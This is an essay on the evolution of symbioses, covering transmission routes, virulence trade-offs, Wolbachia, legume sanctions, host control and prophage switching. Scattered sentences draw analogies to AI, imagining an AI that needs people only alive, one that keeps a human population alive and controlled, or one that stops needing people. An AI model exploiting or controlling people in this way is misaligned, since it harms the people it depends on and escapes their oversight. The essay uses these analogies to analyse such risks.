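Strains that share a host can stop being rivals. National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends* describes an experiment in which Bull and Sachs made two viruses, f1 and IKe, share bacterial hosts for 50 rounds. Sharing harmed both viruses at first, but by the end f1 was making 50 times as many copies of itself as before and IKe 1,000 times as many. The two genomes were often in the same shell. Viruses that travel together to the next host succeed or fail together, so they have less to gain by competing.

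This suggests that the number of AI systems matters, as well as what each would do alone. If several drew on the same people's resources, one that took less might simply leave more for the others.

### When the host's offspring inherit the symbiont

R0 counts only infections of other hosts, but a symbiont that passes to its host's offspring also gains when the host reproduces. An illustrative model can show how much difference this makes.

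Let *e* be exploitation, the share of the host's reproductive effort that the symbiont takes for itself, from 0 to 1. The host leaves *F* = 2(1 − *e*) offspring, and a share *a* of them inherit the symbiont. Exploitation also lets the symbiont infect *T* = *k*√*e* other hosts, where *k* reflects how easy they are to reach. The symbiont's success is the number of hosts it reaches by both routes:

success = *aF*(*e*) + *T*(*e*)

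With each increase in exploitation, the symbiont loses some hosts it would have reached through inheritance and gains some through infection. The loss and gain balance when *e* = (*k*/4*a*)². If this value is more than 1, the best level of exploitation for the symbiont is 1.

| Share of offspring that inherit (*a*) | Ease of infecting others (*k*) | Best exploitation (*e*) | Host's offspring (*F*) |
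|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A symbiont that can't infect other hosts does best by taking nothing from its host. If it can infect them, it benefits from some exploitation even when all of the host's offspring inherit it. Doubling the ease of infection from 1 to 2 quadruples the level of exploitation that is best for the symbiont, and so does halving the share of offspring that inherit it. With both changes, the symbiont does best by using up the host entirely, even though half of any offspring would have inherited it.

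The model includes no way for the symbiont to help its host, so it can explain restraint but not mutualism. But a symbiont that spread only by inheritance would gain from helping its host have more offspring, if it could. This is why biologists expect vertical transmission to favour mutualism and horizontal transmission to favour harm.

A similar question is whether an AI lineage spreads only when its users do well or can also spread by other routes, as AI personas that pass from user to user might.

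### Experiments that changed the route

Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991) tested this prediction by controlling how filamentous phages spread and letting them evolve. Filamentous phages are viruses that multiply inside bacteria without killing them. When an infected bacterium divides, its daughter cells inherit the phage, and phage particles that leave the cell can infect other bacteria.

The phages in this early work carried a gene for antibiotic resistance, which could benefit their hosts. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (Shapiro, Williams and Turner, 2016) reports that such phages evolved to become more beneficial to the bacteria over repeated transfers to fresh cultures. In follow-up work, phages that spread only vertically stopped producing infectious particles, so they could no longer be transmitted horizontally. Some lost parts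 of their genome and survived as small loops of DNA in the cell, and others inserted themselves into the bacterial chromosome.

Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, made a filamentous phage alternate between the two routes. They prevented horizontal spread except at set intervals, when every phage had to infect new bacteria. The phage weakened its hosts without killing them, so a phage that multiplied faster could release more particles for the next round of infection, but it would also do more harm to the bacteria through which it spread between rounds. As the paper's title indicates, virulence evolved in line with this trade-off.

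#### Algae in jellyfish

Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, started with mutualistic algae that live in upside-down jellyfish. The jellyfish mostly acquire these algae from seawater. The researchers let the algae pass only from parent to offspring in one treatment and made them spread infectiously between hosts in the other.

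Compared with the vertically transmitted algae, the horizontally transmitted ones multiplied faster inside the jellyfish and left them at a higher rate. They also reduced the hosts' growth and reproduction. The result is close to what the inheritance model predicts and shows that a helpful symbiont can evolve towards harm in the laboratory when its route of transmission changes.

Sachs and Wilcox call the result a shift to parasitism. But they compared the two groups of algae with each other, and a jellyfish that does worse with one group than with the other might still do better than it would with no algae. The comparison therefore shows that the algae moved towards parasitism, but not necessarily that they became parasites by the no-interaction baseline.

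They also found that more harmful algae were not always more successful, because harming the host could also reduce the algae's own success. Such a trade-off may help explain why jellyfish algae in nature remain helpful even though they spread horizontally.

#### Bacteria in amoebae

Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) reported the clearest measurements of harm in *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*. They studied *Parachlamydia acanthamoebae*, a relative of the bacteria that cause chlamydia in people. The bacterium lives inside amoebae, passes to both daughter cells when an amoeba divides, and can also leave its host as a tough infectious particle.

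For the vertical treatment, the researchers kept infected amoebae growing for 14 months, removed the infectious particles every day and never added new hosts. For the horizontal treatment, they collected the particles once a week, used them to infect fresh amoebae and threw the old amoebae away. The bacteria went through about 525 generations in the vertical treatment and 560 in the horizontal one.

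Herrera and colleagues then infected fresh amoebae with bacteria from each treatment. Amoebae with the horizontally transmitted bacteria grew about half as fast as uninfected ones. The researchers could not distinguish the growth rate of amoebae with the vertically transmitted bacteria from that of uninfected ones. Six hours after infection, host cells also contained about twice as many of the horizontally transmitted bacteria as of the vertically transmitted ones.

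Most of the change came from variants that already existed. The original population contained 1,436 genetic variants, and 1,161 of them became much more common in the horizontal treatment than in the vertical one. Only 9 new variants appeared in the horizontal treatment. Evolution towards harm can therefore be fast when a population already contains harmful variants, because it doesn't depend on new mutations.

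The treatments diverged because the horizontally transmitted bacteria became more harmful. The vertically transmitted bacteria stayed much like their ancestors, which had lived under similar conditions in the laboratory. After more than 500 generations they were close to commensals, so vertical transmission had kept the relationship mild but had not produced a mutualism.

In the horizontal treatment, the researchers also discarded all the amoebae at the end of each week, so bacteria gained nothing by keeping a host alive past then. Some of the extra harm may have evolved for this reason, and the experiment can't separate it from the effect of the route. Herrera and colleagues describe no replicate populations for either treatment in their main text. Their repeated growth measurements make it likely that the two populations really differed, but they don't make it likely that other populations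 would evolve the same way.

#### A phage that did not follow the prediction

Shapiro and colleagues used far more replicates, with 18 populations in each of four treatments. They grew phage M13 with *E. coli* in small wells for 20 rounds. The phage was helpful from the start, since bacteria with it grew faster and reached a higher density than bacteria without it. The treatments differed in how many of the hosts at the start of each round were newly added, uninfected bacteria: none, about 1%, about half or all.

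The phage that met only new hosts did not become the most harmful, although it should have if horizontal transmission favours harm. When the researchers put it into the original bacteria, the bacteria grew about as well as before. The phage showed no sign of having become a parasite, but this is not strong evidence that it remained as beneficial, because the bacteria's growth did not differ significantly from that of uninfected bacteria either.

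Among bacteria that evolved together with their phages, only those in the treatment with 1% new hosts grew significantly faster than the original infected bacteria, so a little horizontal transmission seems to have gone with more benefit. Yet phages from the treatments with 0%, 1% and 50% new hosts reduced the density of the original bacteria below that of uninfected ones. A phage could thus be a parasite of the original bacteria even if the bacteria that had evolved with it were thriving.

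Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the bacteria evolved to tolerate the harm the phages did. In the treatment with only new hosts, they replaced the bacteria every round, so the bacteria could not evolve. The treatments therefore differed in the bacteria's chance to adapt as well as in the route of transmission, and Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the two.

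In 15 of the 18 populations given no new hosts, the researchers could no longer recover any phage, although the phage had been beneficial. They suggest that it may have disappeared by chance. A newly infected cell contains about 30 to 50 copies of the phage's DNA, but this falls to about 5 to 15 after the cell divides, and some daughter cells eventually receive none. In their model of the experiment, a helpful phage could die out this way even when more than 90% of daughter cells kept it. A symbiont that spreads only by inheritance cannot get back into a host that loses it, so vertical transmission can end a mutualism as well as protect it.

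### Harmful symbionts that mothers pass on

The bacterium *Wolbachia* shows that an inherited symbiont can still harm its host. Insects usually get it from their mothers, through the egg, and males normally don't pass it on. Its spread therefore depends on how many daughters an infected female has, whereas her own reproductive success also depends on her sons.

Suppose a female would raise 50 sons and 50 daughters, and she carries a bacterium that only mothers pass on. If the bacterium kills the sons, and the food they would have eaten lets 10 more daughters survive, it reaches 60 daughters instead of 50, but its host leaves 60 offspring instead of 100. Some strains of *Wolbachia* do kill males, and others turn genetic males into females or let females reproduce without mating.

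*Wolbachia* kills embryos when infected males mate with uninfected females. Hoffmann and Cooper explain that this helps the bacterium spread only once it is common enough to pass a tipping point. Beyond that point, uninfected females lose so many embryos that infected females leave more offspring, and the bacterium spreads to most of the population.

A female in such a population may be better off with *Wolbachia* than without it, but part of her advantage exists only because the bacterium in other insects kills the embryos of uninfected females. Comparing infected and uninfected insects in the same population can therefore make *Wolbachia* look more beneficial than comparing infected insects with those in a population it never reached, where no embryos would die this way.

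These cases limit the idea that vertical transmission aligns the interests of host and symbiont, but they don't refute it. Selection favours whatever increases the number of hosts that inherit the symbiont, which can differ from the host's reproductive success. Hoffmann and Cooper add that selection to keep the embryo-killing effect is weak and that the genes for it often decay. In theory, the effect should therefore weaken over time.

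*Wolbachia* too spreads horizontally as well as vertically. It often moves between host species over evolutionary time, probably through plants or parasitic wasps. When researchers forced it to spread horizontally among pill bugs, a strain that had done little damage reached high densities in its hosts' bodies and became highly virulent, as trade-off theory would predict.

### How well the theory holds up

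Ebert and Bull (2003) challenged the trade-off model and questioned whether anyone could use it to manage disease virulence. One difficulty is that the theory contains two claims, one better supported than the other.

Good evidence supports the claim that parasites which multiply faster tend to spread faster and do more harm. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* cites studies of malaria, HIV and parasites of water fleas and monarch butterflies, along with a meta-analysis of several systems. But the theory predicts intermediate virulence only if each increase in harm also brings a smaller gain in spread than the last. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* points out that most models assume this and few studies have tested it. Myxoma virus is one of the cases that support it. Without this assumption, the theory can explain why parasites harm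 their hosts, but not why the harm settles at an intermediate level.

The theory also explains little of the harm that does not help a parasite spread. *Assessing the risk of vaccine-driven virulence evolution in SARS-CoV-2* gives two conditions for virulence to rise: a higher transmission rate must be heritable, and it must come with greater harm. A microbe that damages an organ from which it cannot spread may meet neither condition.

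Even where there is a trade-off, something other than the host's death may limit virulence. *Death is overrated* considers whether detection could do so. If people isolate or remove animals that look ill, a parasite that causes obvious symptoms loses its chance to spread before its host dies. The formula can include this as another way for an infection to end, but the parasite might then evolve to cause harm that is less visible without necessarily causing less of it.

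Defenders of the theory can reply that its critics have mostly shown that it needs more detail. Predictions about a particular parasite may fail because researchers guessed the wrong trade-off curve or overlooked a second strain. This is a fair reply, but a theory that can fit almost any level of virulence after the fact is little help in predicting virulence unless researchers have already measured the trade-off.

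Hoang and colleagues note that the same bacterium and phage evolved differently in rich growth medium than in soil. A laboratory experiment that changes the route of transmission can show what effect the route can have, but in nature other conditions may have a larger effect.

Many mutualists spread horizontally, as the National Science Foundation (2003) observed in its summary of a grant for the jellyfish experiment. Examples include the root bacteria of legumes and most of the algae in corals. This is the most obvious difficulty for the idea that horizontal transmission favours harm. One answer is that it favours harm only if harm increases spread. Shapiro and colleagues cite theory in which symbionts that help their hosts more also infect more new ones, so horizontal transmission speeds the evolution of mutualism. The other answer is that hosts can reward helpful symbionts and penalize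 harmful ones, so a symbiont that can move to another host still loses by giving less.

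## Dependence, sanctions and control between partners

A host gives up resources to reward a helpful symbiont, as a legume does when it sends sugars to its root bacteria. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the host needs. Biologists call a partnership obligate for an organism that cannot survive without it and facultative for one that can. But dependence can mean that an organism needs its partner to be alive, needs the partner's active cooperation, or is unable to leave.

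A tapeworm needs its host alive but doesn't need the host's cooperation. An AI might likewise need people alive because its operators had set it to shut down if they died. A legume in poor soil needs its root bacteria to keep fixing nitrogen, and gains nothing if they merely survive. An AI might similarly need people to keep repairing its chips. Many of the bacteria that insects inherit cannot live elsewhere because they have lost the genes to do so, and an AI might be unable to run on any computers but people's.

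### Which needs make help worth rewarding

A simple model with invented numbers shows how these needs differ. A host gives its symbiont *r* units of food, and the symbiont dies if it gets less than 1. The host gains *A* from having a living symbiont and *N* from each unit of help. The symbiont provides √*r* units of help, so each extra unit of food brings less extra help than the last. As long as *r* is at least 1,

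host's net gain = *A* + *N*√*r* − *r*

This is highest when *r* = *N*²/4, or when *r* = 1 if *N*²/4 is less than 1.

| Gain from a living symbiont (*A*) | Value of each unit of help (*N*) | Best amount of food (*r*) | Units of help | Host's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| 20 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 36 |
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Raising *A* from 20 to 100 makes the symbiont's survival far more valuable to the host, but the host still does best by providing only the minimum food. It gains from giving more only if it values the symbiont's help. Halving the value of that help, from 8 to 4, cuts the best amount of food by three quarters.

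The formula does not include what the host would lose by leaving. That loss affects whether the host stays, but a host that cannot leave gains nothing by feeding its symbiont more. The symbiont's ability to leave, however, can raise the amount of food the host provides. If the symbiont could get 3 units elsewhere, a host that needed it only alive would have to provide 3 units instead of 1 to keep it.

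The same reasoning applies when the symbiont rewards help, as an AI would if it paid people for their work. An AI that needed people alive would have a reason to keep them alive, but not to make them better off.

A symbiont that spreads only by inheritance may help its host, but it would do so even if the host gave it nothing extra in return, so its help is not a reward for the host's cooperation.

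The model also assumes that the host can get more help only by giving more food. A host that can force its symbiont to help may give little food even if it needs the help badly.

### Acacias without browsing mammals

The whistling-thorn acacia of East Africa houses ants in hollow, swollen thorns and feeds them nectar from glands near its leaves. Some of these ants attack animals that browse on the tree. *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores* (Palmer, 2008) compares six plots in Kenya that were open to wildlife with six where fences had kept out all wild herbivores heavier than 15 kilograms since 1995.

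After ten years, the trees inside the fences had fewer swollen thorns, and most had fewer working nectar glands. These trees were about 47 to 70 years old and had been alive long before the fences went up, so the change was probably a conditional switch in individual trees rather than an evolved shift.

Four species of ant compete for the trees. The most common in the open plots is *Crematogaster mimosae*, which defends its tree aggressively, drinks a lot of nectar and raises its young in the swollen thorns. Inside the fences, it held over 30% fewer trees and its colonies were 47% smaller. It responded half as strongly when researchers disturbed a tree, and was twice as likely to tend scale insects, which suck the tree's sap.

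Another ant, *C. sjostedti*, barely uses the nectar and nests in tunnels that beetle larvae bore into the wood. It doubled its share of trees inside the fences. Over eight years, trees with *C. sjostedti* grew more slowly than trees with other ants and died at twice the rate. When researchers removed this ant from some trees, those trees had 77% fewer beetle attacks over the next 18 months than trees that kept it.

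With the large browsers gone, the trees no longer needed ants to repel them, but beetles were still a danger, and *C. mimosae* seems to protect trees from beetles too. A host that cuts rewards when one need falls can therefore lose help that it still needs.

The trees also seem to respond to damage, though damage is only a rough guide to how much they need guards. Inside the fences, trees with a third ant, *C. nigriceps*, kept most of their thorns and nectar glands. This ant prunes its tree's buds, and Palmer suggests that the tree reacts to pruning as it would to browsing. A symbiont might therefore keep its rewards by mimicking the damage it is rewarded for preventing.

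The evidence that the fences harmed the trees is indirect. It comes from comparing trees with different ants, not from comparing the growth and survival of all trees inside the fences with those outside. It doesn't include whatever the trees gained when large mammals stopped eating them.

### Legumes with fertilizer

Fertilizer reduces a legume's need for root bacteria. In *Long‐term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less‐cooperative mutualists*, Weese, Heath and colleagues (2015) tested rhizobia from a 22-year fertilizer experiment in Michigan. According to the University of Illinois, the experiment used pairs of plots in six fields, with one plot in each pair fertilized and the other never fertilized. The researchers grew legumes in a greenhouse with rhizobia from both kinds of plot. Plants with rhizobia from the fertilized plots produced 17–30% less biomass than those with rhizobia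 from the unfertilized plots. The difference persisted when the bacteria lived under the same conditions, which suggests that the bacteria had evolved, whereas the acacias changed what they provided.

In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (2026), Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues returned to the site after 33 years of fertilization. They gave clover seedlings a mixture of soil and its microbes instead of isolated strains. Seedlings given soil from the fertilized plots produced 55% less biomass than those given soil from the unfertilized plots.

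This was partly because clover's main partner was about a third as common in the fertilized soil. When this partner was rare, seedlings were less likely to form nodules, the small root growths where rhizobia live. The nodules that did form were also far more likely to contain bacteria with a set of symbiosis genes that makes them poor partners. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to each cause, though the effect of the genes fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.069).

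A host can therefore lose help without any of its partners becoming less helpful, because good partners can become harder to find. Adding more of them to the soil may not solve the problem, because any bacteria that outcompeted clover's partner there before may do so again.

Neither experiment shows that the plants' lower need for nitrogen caused the bacteria to change. GEMS's *untangling multiple ecological drivers of rhizobium evolution under nitrogen enrichment* describes a follow-up experiment designed to separate several possible causes. Fertilizer also reduces the number of legumes and the light that reaches them, and either change could affect which bacteria do well. Jennifer Lau, who worked on both studies, told the LTER Network, which coordinates long-term ecological research, that it was unknown whether the bacteria would become cooperative again if fertilization stopped.

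### A cell that lost its mitochondria

A host may lose a symbiont when something else can do its work. Mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in animal cells, descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Karnkowska and colleagues (2016) reported in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle* that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria.

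The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lived where there was little oxygen and had stopped using mitochondria as their main source of energy. Most organisms in such places still keep a reduced form of mitochondria, because it helps them make iron–sulphur clusters, which many enzymes need. But the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* acquired bacterial genes that let them make these clusters elsewhere in the cell. A related organism has the same replacement pathway and still has reduced mitochondria, which suggests that *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after the replacement was in place.

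The order of events is clearer here than for most of the seed plants that lost their root fungi. But in both cases the host gave up the symbiont, whereas an AI that no longer needed people would be a symbiont giving up its host.

### Dependence without benefit

An organism can also come to need a partner that has not made it better off. Dedeine, Vavre and colleagues used antibiotics to remove *Wolbachia* from the wasp *Asobara tabida*, and females without the bacterium could not produce mature eggs (*Removing symbiotic Wolbachia bacteria specifically inhibits oogenesis in a parasitic wasp*, 2001).

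Removing *Wolbachia* makes it look indispensable to *A. tabida*, but many other wasps make eggs without it, and the ancestors of *A. tabida* presumably did too. One explanation is that the bacterium interferes with how ovary cells die, and the wasp evolved to compensate. When the bacterium disappears, the compensation remains and too many cells die. If this is right, the wasp came to need *Wolbachia* without gaining any ability from it, which would be an example of the "addiction" that Hoffmann and Cooper describe.

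Plasmids are small pieces of DNA that live in bacteria and copy themselves separately from the chromosome. Some create dependence more directly, because the cell needs them only for protection against a poison they make themselves. Drew and colleagues describe plasmids that make a long-lasting poison and an antidote that breaks down quickly. If a daughter cell does not inherit the plasmid, the antidote runs out and the remaining poison can kill the cell.

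A host can even come to depend on a former parasite. Sørensen and colleagues review an experiment by Jeon on amoebae that bacteria had infected by chance. At first, the infected amoebae grew slowly and some died. Five years later, they grew normally, though they carried just as many bacteria. Jeon then swapped nuclei between these amoebae and the original ones, and found that the evolved nucleus could no longer survive without the bacteria.

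Sørensen and colleagues count the result as a mutualism, but normal growth means only that the amoebae had recovered from the harm. If they did no better than amoebae that had never been exposed to the bacteria, they had become dependent without a net benefit.

### How a symbiont can become trapped

Symbionts can become dependent in the same way. In a model by Law and Dieckmann that Sørensen and colleagues describe, a host captures and exploits another species. Free-living members of that species must use resources to avoid capture, while those inside the host can save these resources.

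Suppose an alga would leave 10 descendants if there were no hosts. Where there are hosts, a free-living alga leaves only 4 because it has to defend itself, while an alga inside a host leaves 6. Living inside the host is then better than living outside, so selection can favour algae that pass to the host's offspring. Once they do, it becomes much harder for them to return to a free life.

Sørensen and colleagues call this a mutualism too, because the alga does better inside the host than outside. It is not a mutualism by the no-interaction baseline, since the alga would have left 10 descendants if it had never met the host. The figure of 4 is like a disagreement point, because it is what the alga gets by living outside the host while the host is still around. A partner can therefore gain by accepting an arrangement and still be worse off than if the other partner did not exist.

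Kelley, Hillary and colleagues, in *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, used populations of self-copying computer programs to study how partners become tied to each other. Each host program could carry one symbiont program. The two interacted only if they performed the same logical operation, such as NOT, which turns true into false. In the mutualism treatment, a matching symbiont gave 75% of its processing time to its host, which was worth four times as much to the host as to the symbiont. Symbionts could pass to the host's offspring or copy themselves into other hosts.

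In one experiment, more complex operations brought hosts larger rewards. Hosts without symbionts evolved complex operations in all 50 populations, but hosts with mutualists kept the simple operation they started with in 48 of 50, because a host that changed its operation lost the symbiont's help. When the researchers deleted the symbionts partway through, the hosts soon evolved complex operations.

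The mutualism restricted how the hosts could evolve, even though they went through more generations than hosts without symbionts. This restriction would matter if their environment changed and the old operation no longer benefited them.

The symbionts, not the hosts, lost the ability to reproduce independently. They soon stopped copying themselves into other hosts and could spread only when their own host reproduced. In the two populations where hosts evolved a more complex operation, the symbionts stayed inside but no longer helped. Their inability to leave had not led the hosts to preserve the mutualism.

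Hosts stopped relying on their symbionts when the symbionts' help was worth less or complex operations earned more. When a host received only as much processing time as its symbiont gave up, hosts evolved complex operations in 44 of 50 populations. Doubling the rewards for complex operations also ended the hosts' dependence in nearly every population.

The experiment has limits as a model of breakdown. Symbionts in the mutualism treatment could become useless but not parasitic, because the software did not let them steal from their hosts. Carrying a useless symbiont also put the host at no disadvantage. Kelley and colleagues suggest that hosts might evolve to get rid of such symbionts if carrying them were a disadvantage.

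### Partner choice and sanctions

A host that needs cooperation has a reason to reward it, but it must direct its rewards to the partners that cooperate. In partner choice, an organism selects its partners or leaves a poor one for a better one. A sanction is a loss that an organism imposes on a partner for failing to cooperate. Bobtail squid choose partners by screening bacteria in several stages before *Vibrio fischeri* can settle in their light organs. People impose a sanction when they withdraw money or computing power from an unhelpful AI system.

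Sanctions matter most when many symbionts share a host. If a legume feeds ten nodules equally and the bacteria in one stop fixing nitrogen, the plant loses a tenth of its supply. Those bacteria bear only a small part of the loss but keep all the energy they save. Bacteria that fix less nitrogen will then tend to spread, unless the plant treats their nodules differently.

*Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (Kiers et al., 2003) tested whether soybeans do this. Strains that fix little nitrogen can differ from good ones in many other ways, so the researchers used a single strain that normally fixes nitrogen. They stopped some of these bacteria from doing so by replacing the surrounding air with argon and oxygen, which let the bacteria breathe but gave them no nitrogen gas.

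The researchers prevented nitrogen fixation in whole plants, in half of a plant's roots, and in individual nodules. This reduced the bacteria's reproductive success by about 50%. The affected nodules also seemed to receive less oxygen, which may be how the plant limited the bacteria inside them.

If a sanction halves a strain's reproduction, withholding nitrogen benefits the strain only if the energy saved would otherwise more than double its number of descendants. The experiment did not measure that saving. Bacteria in argon and oxygen may still spend energy on the machinery for fixing nitrogen, while a strain that had evolved to fix less could use this energy to reproduce. The result therefore shows that soybeans penalize failure to fix nitrogen, but not that the penalty outweighs the benefit of every form of cheating.

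Sanctions also use up some of the host's resources. Sørensen and colleagues summarize a model by Frank in which individuals can invest in policing, which represses competition within a group and makes cheating less profitable. Well-supplied individuals double their investment in policing, while poorly supplied ones invest nothing. A host that badly needs cooperation may therefore have too few resources to enforce it.

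### Sanctions or starvation of unproductive tissue

Plants often send fewer resources to parts that give little back, such as shaded leaves or roots in poor soil. A soybean might treat an unproductive nodule the same way, even if its ancestors had never faced cheating bacteria. On this view, Kiers and colleagues found an ordinary growth response, not a defence that evolved against cheats. Sørensen and colleagues mention Frederickson's related idea that partner choice might have evolved from feedback that existed before the symbiosis.

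The experiments rule out one simple version of this objection, that a plant lacking nitrogen might grow poorly and so have less food for all its bacteria. That could explain the results for whole plants, but not for half of the roots or individual nodules, where working and non-working nodules shared a plant. The plant must have responded differently to different parts of its roots. It is still unclear whether it did so through a special sanction or a general rule for dividing resources.

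Either way, strains that provide less nitrogen leave fewer descendants, so selection favours helping. The soybeans do not seem to detect cheating itself. They penalized the bacteria in argon and oxygen for failing to deliver nitrogen, even though these bacteria were the same strain as the others and had no way of delivering it.

The origin of the response matters more for predicting when it will stop. A rule that sends resources to productive tissue might weaken when a plant can get nitrogen from the soil, because a working nodule is then worth less to it. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* discusses another soybean experiment by Kiers and colleagues, in which adding nitrate reduced nodule size and bacterial fitness by the same proportion in more and less helpful nodules.

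When a plant needs less help from its bacteria, it can reward them all less without removing the advantage of helping. Suppose helpful bacteria leave 100 descendants and less helpful ones leave 50. If nitrate lowers the plant's need for help and cuts both numbers by 40%, they leave 60 and 30, so the helpful bacteria still leave twice as many.

This makes the decline in Michigan harder to explain. Models of sanctions predict that fertilizer should have little effect on how helpful the bacteria are if legumes keep penalizing poor partners as strongly as before. But those models assume that plants can penalize even moderately poor partners when the soil contains nitrogen, and few studies have shown this. Other field research found that different ways of managing crops had little effect on the mutualism, although those methods also changed the soil in other ways. Bedwell and colleagues list weaker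 sanctions as one possible cause of the decline in Michigan but did not test this explanation.

### When one partner controls the other

A host that controls its symbiont can benefit from it while giving little in return. The single-celled *Paramecium bursaria* needs its *Chlorella* algae to photosynthesize, because otherwise they supply it with no carbon. The algae release about 57% of the carbon they fix to the host. The host gives them nitrogen in return, but they appear to be more deficient in nitrogen than free-living algae.

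Sørensen and colleagues describe how the host keeps the exchange in its favour. It encloses the algae in its own membranes, which lets it regulate what reaches them, and it limits how often they divide. In a mathematical model, the host gets the most carbon for the nitrogen it gives up by adjusting the number of algae to the light, keeping the most in dim light. In prolonged darkness, the host eventually digests or expels them.

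The host controls only the algae inside it. *Chlorella* lineages have moved into and out of symbiosis several times, and in some pairs the alga can live alone while the host cannot. A host can be the more dependent partner and still control the algae it has captured.

Mitochondria have even less independence. Most of the genes of their bacterial ancestors have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. In people, mitochondrial DNA codes for only 13 proteins, and genes in the nucleus code for the other thousand or so that mitochondria use, including some they need to copy their DNA. Mitochondria have persisted for more than a billion years, but the cell largely controls when they multiply and which damaged ones it destroys.

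Hosts do not fully control even their mitochondria. In many plant species, some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria usually pass to the next generation through seeds, not pollen, so they gain if the plant makes more seeds instead, much as some *Wolbachia* gain by killing males. Plants have evolved genes in the nucleus that restore pollen production.

People control domesticated species by deciding which plants and animals reproduce. Maize can no longer scatter its own seeds and depends on people to plant them. Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens at any one time, far more than the wild junglefowl from which chickens descend. Domestication has benefited chickens enormously as measured by fitness. But many farmed chickens live short lives in poor conditions, so domestication may have harmed them as measured by welfare.

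Mohseni measures human outcomes by people's preferences instead of their number of descendants. This matters because a large human population that an AI kept alive and controlled could count as an evolutionary success and still be worse off than people were before AI. For now, people mostly control AI reproduction, because they decide which models to train, copy and delete.

A partner that controls another can also reduce the other's numbers when it no longer needs them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915, most of them for work. As tractors, trucks and cars replaced them, people bred fewer, and by 1960 only about 3 million remained. This decline did not require people to become hostile to the animals.

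## Symbionts that switch from help to harm within one lifetime

The workhorse declined without any change in human genes. A symbiont can also switch from help to harm without a new mutation, because past selection has already built a rule that links its behaviour to a cue it can detect. The switch can take minutes, and if all the individuals that carry the rule meet the same cue, they may all switch at once.

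### A virus that protects its host and then destroys it

Lambda, a virus of *E. coli*, is a temperate phage, meaning it can either kill a bacterium or lie dormant inside it. To kill, it copies itself, bursts the cell and releases about 100 new phages. To lie dormant, it inserts its DNA into the bacterium's chromosome, and the bacterium copies that DNA along with its own each time it divides. *E. coli* infected by a single phage usually dies. According to *Counting to two*, dormancy is more likely when several phages enter one cell together, which indicates that uninfected bacteria are scarce nearby.

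A dormant phage makes a repressor, a protein that blocks the genes for killing the cell. The repressor also blocks those genes in any other lambda phage that enters, so the bacterium is immune to further attack by that phage. This immunity can also protect neighbouring bacteria. In *Protection of bacteriophage-sensitive Escherichia coli by lysogens*, Brown, Mitarai and Sneppen (2022) mixed immune bacteria with susceptible ones and added lambda. Most of the susceptible bacteria survived if at least 98% of the mixture was immune at the start. None survived when they replaced the immune bacteria with a strain that lambda cannot attach to, which suggests that the immune cells had been absorbing the phages.

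The switch begins when something damages the bacterium's DNA. The damage activates a protein called RecA, which turns on the bacterium's repair genes (the SOS response) and also causes the phage's repressor to cut itself in two. As the repressor disappears, the killing genes turn on and start an irreversible process in which the phage copies itself and bursts the cell.

Experiments have established each of these steps, but why the switch evolved is a matter of interpretation. Shkilnyj, Colon and Koudelka (2013), in *Bacteriophage 434 Hex Protein Prevents RecA-Mediated Repressor Autocleavage*, give the usual explanation, that the switch lets phages escape from hosts that may not survive. This fits the theory that a symbiont gains less from sparing a host that has little time left to live.

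But a damaged host can sometimes survive. *SOS-mediated prophage induction constrains resistance evolution to DNA-damaging antibiotics* (Zamora, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on *Salmonella* grown with ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that breaks DNA. A dose of 0.025 micrograms per millilitre stopped the growth of bacteria that carried dormant phages, while bacteria without phages tolerated up to 0.035. When the researchers disabled the phage's ability to reactivate, the bacteria carrying it tolerated about as much as those without phages. Between those two doses, the phages were destroying hosts that could have tolerated the antibiotic.

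Some phages also have ways to avoid reacting to minor damage. Phage 434, a relative of lambda, makes a protein called Hex that makes it harder for RecA to trigger the switch. Without Hex, bacteria in ordinary conditions released 30 times as many phages. Shkilnyj and colleagues suggest that Hex prevents false alarms.

### When a phage gains by leaving

A phage can still do better by killing a host that might have lived, depending on how easily its offspring can find new hosts. In *Regulation of prophage induction and lysogenization by phage communication systems*, Bruce, Lion and colleagues (2021) use a mathematical model to show that selection favours dormancy when one dormant phage contributes more to future reproduction than all the particles released when a cell bursts.

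The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A host that survives leaves 4 descendants carrying the phage, and a host that bursts releases 100 phage particles. For simplicity, a newly infected cell counts as much as a descendant of the old host.

| Host's chance of surviving | Each particle's chance of infecting a new host | Infected cells if the phage stays | Infected cells if it leaves | Better for the phage |
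|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 4 | 2 | Stay |
| 25% | 2% | 1 | 2 | Leave |
| 100% | 10% | 4 | 10 | Leave |
| 25% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5 | Stay |

In the second row, the phage leaves because its host is failing. In the third, the host is healthy, but so many other hosts are available that the phage does better by killing it. In the last row, the host will probably die, but the phage should stay because there are almost no other hosts to infect.

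A phage that detected only DNA damage would respond wrongly in the last two rows. *Temperate phage evolve to integrate host stress and quorum signals* therefore predicts that phages facing both stressed hosts and a changing supply of new hosts will evolve to respond to both. The paper studies phi3T, a phage with a chemical signal that tracks this supply.

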